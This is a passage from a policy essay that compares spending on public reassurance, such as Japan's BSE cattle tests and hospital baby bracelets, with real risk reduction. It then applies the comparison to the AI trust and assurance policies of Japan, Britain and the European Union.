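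Another argument is that people's fears can express values that experts leave out, such as consent and fairness. Supporters of testing every cow also pointed out that scientists had misjudged BSE before. Someone who expects them to be wrong again may want an extra barrier even if the best current estimate is that it does nothing. That is a view about how to act when knowledge is incomplete, so more information about prions, the proteins that cause BSE, might not change it.

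Distrust can also keep people from using something that would make them safer. The Science Council's 2020 report gives self-driving cars as its example. The Council hoped they would prevent crashes caused by human error, make up for a shortage of bus and lorry drivers, and help old people who have given up their licences. But passengers have to feel secure in a vehicle without a driver, and other motorists have to feel secure beside it. Pedestrians also can't make eye contact with a driver before crossing.

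According to the council, more than 3,000 people a year die on Japan's roads. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were half as deadly as human drivers, they would save about 150 lives a year, and those lives would be lost if public distrust kept the cars off the road. But if the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about 300 extra deaths a year, which the same distrust would prevent. This argument for reassuring the public therefore works only once someone has shown that the cars are safer.

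### Schneier's defence of security theatre

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He usually uses it as a criticism, but his 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater* partly defends such measures. His example is the electronic bracelets that some maternity wards put on newborns to prevent kidnapping. Kidnappings from hospitals are extremely rare, so the bracelets prevent very few, but they let parents relax when a nurse takes the baby away for a test.

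Schneier's other example is the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies introduced after someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982. The poisonings had made people much more afraid than the danger justified. A determined poisoner could get past the packaging, but it brought people's fear closer to the real risk.

Schneier's defence of security theatre applies only when people feel less safe than they are. Too much theatre makes them feel safer than they are, which is dangerous. A government therefore has to know the actual risk before using theatre to reassure people. The risk of babies being kidnapped from hospitals was known, but the risk from a new technology may not be.

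Worry can also be useful when the risk is fairly low. The 2005 report describes early automatic brakes that could stop a car before it hit an obstacle. Their designers deliberately let the car hit the obstacle at low speed, so that drivers would keep braking for themselves. This made the system less protective and less reassuring.

### Cost, deception and demands for zero risk

The cattle tests cost little per serving, but the total could still be large. If a country tests a million young cattle a year at $40 each, it spends $40 million. If a road-safety programme could save one life for every $4 million, the same money would save ten people a year. Supporters can reply that governments don't normally spend every spare dollar on saving lives, and that relief for millions of people has some value. They still have to explain why people who weren't worried should pay for it. Every resident of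 Happyville wants the plant, but in Japan taxpayers who had never worried about beef helped to pay for the tests.

The beef ban also strained Japan's relations with the United States. While Japan was reviewing its policy, members of the US Congress proposed retaliation, and the Science Council thought the dispute had stirred up anti-American feeling in Japan.

Deception is a more serious objection. Happyville's residents want to avoid cancer, and they would pay for the plant because they think it will help. A director who takes their money knowing the plant won't help is selling them something they don't want. Japan's ministers did something similar in 2001 when they told people the tests would reliably find suspect animals.

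A government can answer this objection by telling people what a measure does and seeing whether they still want it. Many parents would probably keep the bracelet even if the hospital told them how rare kidnapping is. The evidence on beef is mixed. In a consumer survey that The Cattle Site reported in 2008, 46% of respondents agreed with testing only cattle over 21 months after reading a scientific explanation. Many of the others may still have wanted every animal tested, though some may have been undecided or not believed the explanation. Misunderstanding helped start the demand for tests, but it may not have been the only reason the demand lasted.

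Critics also argue that reassurance creates demand for more reassurance. The Science Council complained of "zero-risk business", in which sellers advertise food as free of additives or pesticides and so imply that other food is dangerous. It thought local governments were doing the same by continuing to test cattle. If a prefecture tests cattle that the experts have exempted, shoppers may conclude that the experts were wrong, and people who accept only zero risk will not be satisfied by further tests.

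The council's own examples indicate that the public is less demanding than this suggests. In 2004 an earthquake derailed a bullet train, the first such derailment since the trains began running 40 years earlier. The council heard no public call to slow the trains down, though it admitted that injuries might have changed the reaction. The cattle tests also ended eventually. Some people want zero risk, but a government doesn't have to assume that everyone does.

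The council considered relieving consumers' anxiety about as important a purpose of food-risk management as protecting their health, but wanted governments to relieve it through honest discussion. Farmers, shoppers, officials and scientists would meet repeatedly to agree on how much risk to accept. They would first have to accept that zero risk is impossible, that cost matters, and that the discussion should be based on science, not emotion. This is a sensible procedure for people who already agree on those points, but some of the disputes about BSE were over them.

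Spending money to make people feel safer is easiest to defend when the risk really is low, the measure is cheap, and people still want it after an honest explanation. The bracelets probably meet all three conditions. The cattle tests did not meet the third in 2001, because ministers gave a misleading explanation. By 2005 the government had explained more, and voters who knew the science and still wanted the tests were making a request that a democracy can reasonably grant.

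### Japan's plans for AI

The Japanese government now wants to relieve worry about AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government sees the slow spread of AI in daily life and work as a major obstacle to developing the technology in Japan. It also lists risks, from wrong answers and discrimination to cyberattacks, and accepts that they "understandably cause public anxiety".

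The government's reasoning has four steps:

1. Officials identify AI's risks promptly and make sure that AI is transparent, fair and safe.
2. This will "dispel public anxiety".
3. People will then be willing to try AI.
4. Wider use will lead to more development, which will produce better AI.

In this reasoning, safety is a way to reassure people, and reassurance is a way to get them to use AI. The government also wants safe AI for other reasons, including national security. But the reasoning does not cover cases where the goals conflict. If an advertising campaign relieved anxiety more cheaply than testing, it would serve steps 3 and 4 just as well.

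The government uses the plan's slogan, "Trustworthy AI", throughout without defining it. The Japanese term, 信頼できるAI, literally means "AI that one can trust". It could describe a system that deserves trust or one that people find easy to trust.

The government also promised to immediately double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI systems. The institute has about 30 staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), so doubling would bring it to about 60. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government chose as its benchmark, has about 200. More evaluators could lower risk by finding faults, but only if developers or ministries act on what they find.

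Members of an expert panel wanted numerical targets, such as the share of citizens who use AI. The government refused, saying it was too early. That was probably good for safety, because an official who has to get 80% of citizens using AI has a reason to play down a fault that would put them off. But the plan also has no targets for errors or accidents, so nobody can use it to check whether AI in Japan is becoming safer.

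Within about six months the government had drafted a revision, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026). It aims for a society where almost everyone, whatever their age, uses AI daily, but it sets no figure or deadline. The 2025 plan had encouraged people to "try it out first", and the draft turns this into a principle that every organisation should experiment and learn without clinging to precedent or the idea that it never makes mistakes. This could help Japan avoid another safety myth like the one about nuclear power, since an organisation that never claimed to be infallible can admit a fault more easily.

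The draft treats the risks as more serious than the 2025 plan did. AI agents now carry out whole tasks by themselves, which makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake and could allow automated cyberattacks. The government also warns against depending on AI so much that people stop thinking carefully. It no longer says that the purpose of managing these risks is to dispel anxiety.

The planned measures are also more specific. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate powerful models and collect reports of incidents and weaknesses, and ministries would use its results to revise their rules. There would also be more public advice desks for people harmed by AI. An advice desk may reassure people just by existing, as the prospect of help did for the computer users in Murayama's surveys. It would also lower risk if officials used the complaints it received to find faulty products.

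### Trust in British and European policy

The British government is clearer about the kind of trust it wants. Its 2024 guide, *Introduction to AI Assurance*, describes assurance as a way to build "justified trust", meaning trust based on reliable evidence about a system. This is close to warranted reassurance, and it implies that assurance should sometimes lower trust. For example, assurance has worked if it shows a hospital that a diagnostic program misses a third of tumours and the hospital then trusts the program less.

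Britain also wants assurance to become a large industry, which could make the checks less rigorous. If developers choose and pay the firms that check their systems, those firms have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had before the trial there. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the government accepted that the quality of the checks was a concern and planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics for the profession. The code would help, but random repeat checks would give buyers better evidence.

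The European Union has made "trustworthy AI" an official goal. In 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The AI Act of 2024 is meant to promote the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the risks, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and declare that the system complies.

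In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue that the Act mistakenly treats an AI system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. People's trust depends on more than risk, especially when a public body uses the system. Trust also comes in degrees and can change over time, whereas a system either passes the Act's assessment or doesn't.

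Suppose a welfare office uses a program to flag possible fraud, and experts judge its error rate acceptable. A claimant may still distrust the office because it has treated them badly before or because nobody there will explain a decision. The claimant also had no say in which error rate was acceptable. Laux and colleagues therefore doubt that the EU can produce trust by certifying acceptable risk, and warn that people could trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

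A defender of the Act could reply that no law can make people feel trust, and that removing systems with unacceptable risks is a reasonable start. That justifies the Act's requirements, but not its use of the word "trustworthy". If officials call a system trustworthy when they mean that its risks are acceptable, people may assume the label covers more than anyone has checked, as they did with the browser padlock.

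| | Stated goal | Basis for trust | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Relieve anxiety so that people use AI | Risk management and government evaluation | "Trustworthy" has no definition |
| Britain | Justified trust | Evidence from assurance | The checks may be poor |
| EU | Wider use of trustworthy AI | Compliance with legal requirements | Acceptable risk is not the same as trustworthiness |

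### Does assurance serve adoption and safety together?

All three governments rely on some version of the argument that people hold back from using AI because they distrust it, that assurance will raise their trust, and that assurance will therefore make AI both more widely used and safer.

Recent Japanese surveys cast doubt on the first step. Nippon.com's *Generative AI Use on the Rise* (2026) reports that 56.3% of people aged 20 to 69 surveyed in June 2026 had used generative AI, the first time the figure had passed half. Use among people in their fifties had risen from a little over 20% in March 2025 to 55%, and use among those in their sixties had reached 45%. Yet 91% of respondents to a newspaper poll feared manipulation through AI-generated falsehoods, according to Ziegler's *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen* (2026).

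Some people who use AI must therefore also fear what it can do. Someone can worry about fake videos and still ask a chatbot for a recipe. Use might have grown even faster without distrust. Most users were looking up information, and distrust may matter more for riskier uses, such as letting AI choose a treatment or make a payment. But because use rose so quickly while concern was widespread, the government can't assume that distrust was the main reason people held back. Some may have had no use for AI until it improved or appeared in software they already had.

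The evidence for the second step, that assurance raises trust, is mixed. Some labels made people more willing to use imaginary products, while seals in another study generally had no effect. Honest assurance will also lower trust in any system that turns out to be worse than people thought.

Even if assurance makes each use of AI safer, total harm can rise:

total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

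Suppose assurance cuts the harm per use by 20%, and the greater trust it produces raises use by 50%. Total harm is then 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2 times the original level. If the benefits also grow by 50%, this may be worthwhile for translation or spelling, but it would not be for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because more use creates more chances for one to happen. Overall harm could still fall if AI replaces something more dangerous, such as a tired driver.

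Adoption and safety can support each other when users can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, because developers then have a reason to fix faults: safer products attract more customers. If users can't tell the difference, a developer can gain just as many customers with a reassuring logo. A government that wants both therefore has to measure safety as well as adoption.

The BSE crisis also led governments to reconsider who should assess risks. According to the Science Council's 2005 report, Britain, France and the EU set up separate food agencies after their ministries lost public trust. These agencies assessed risks and gave advice, while politicians still decided what to do. Japan created a similar body, the Food Safety Commission, in 2003. The separation was supposed to keep a ministry that promoted farming from also deciding whether farm products were dangerous.

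Japan's AI plan gives the Cabinet Office a leading role both in promoting AI and in strengthening the institute that evaluates it. The institute may still reach independent conclusions, but the public needs some way to tell whether it does. If the institute published a serious fault it had found in a popular model, and ministries stopped using the model until the developer fixed it, that would be better evidence of its independence than doubling its staff.
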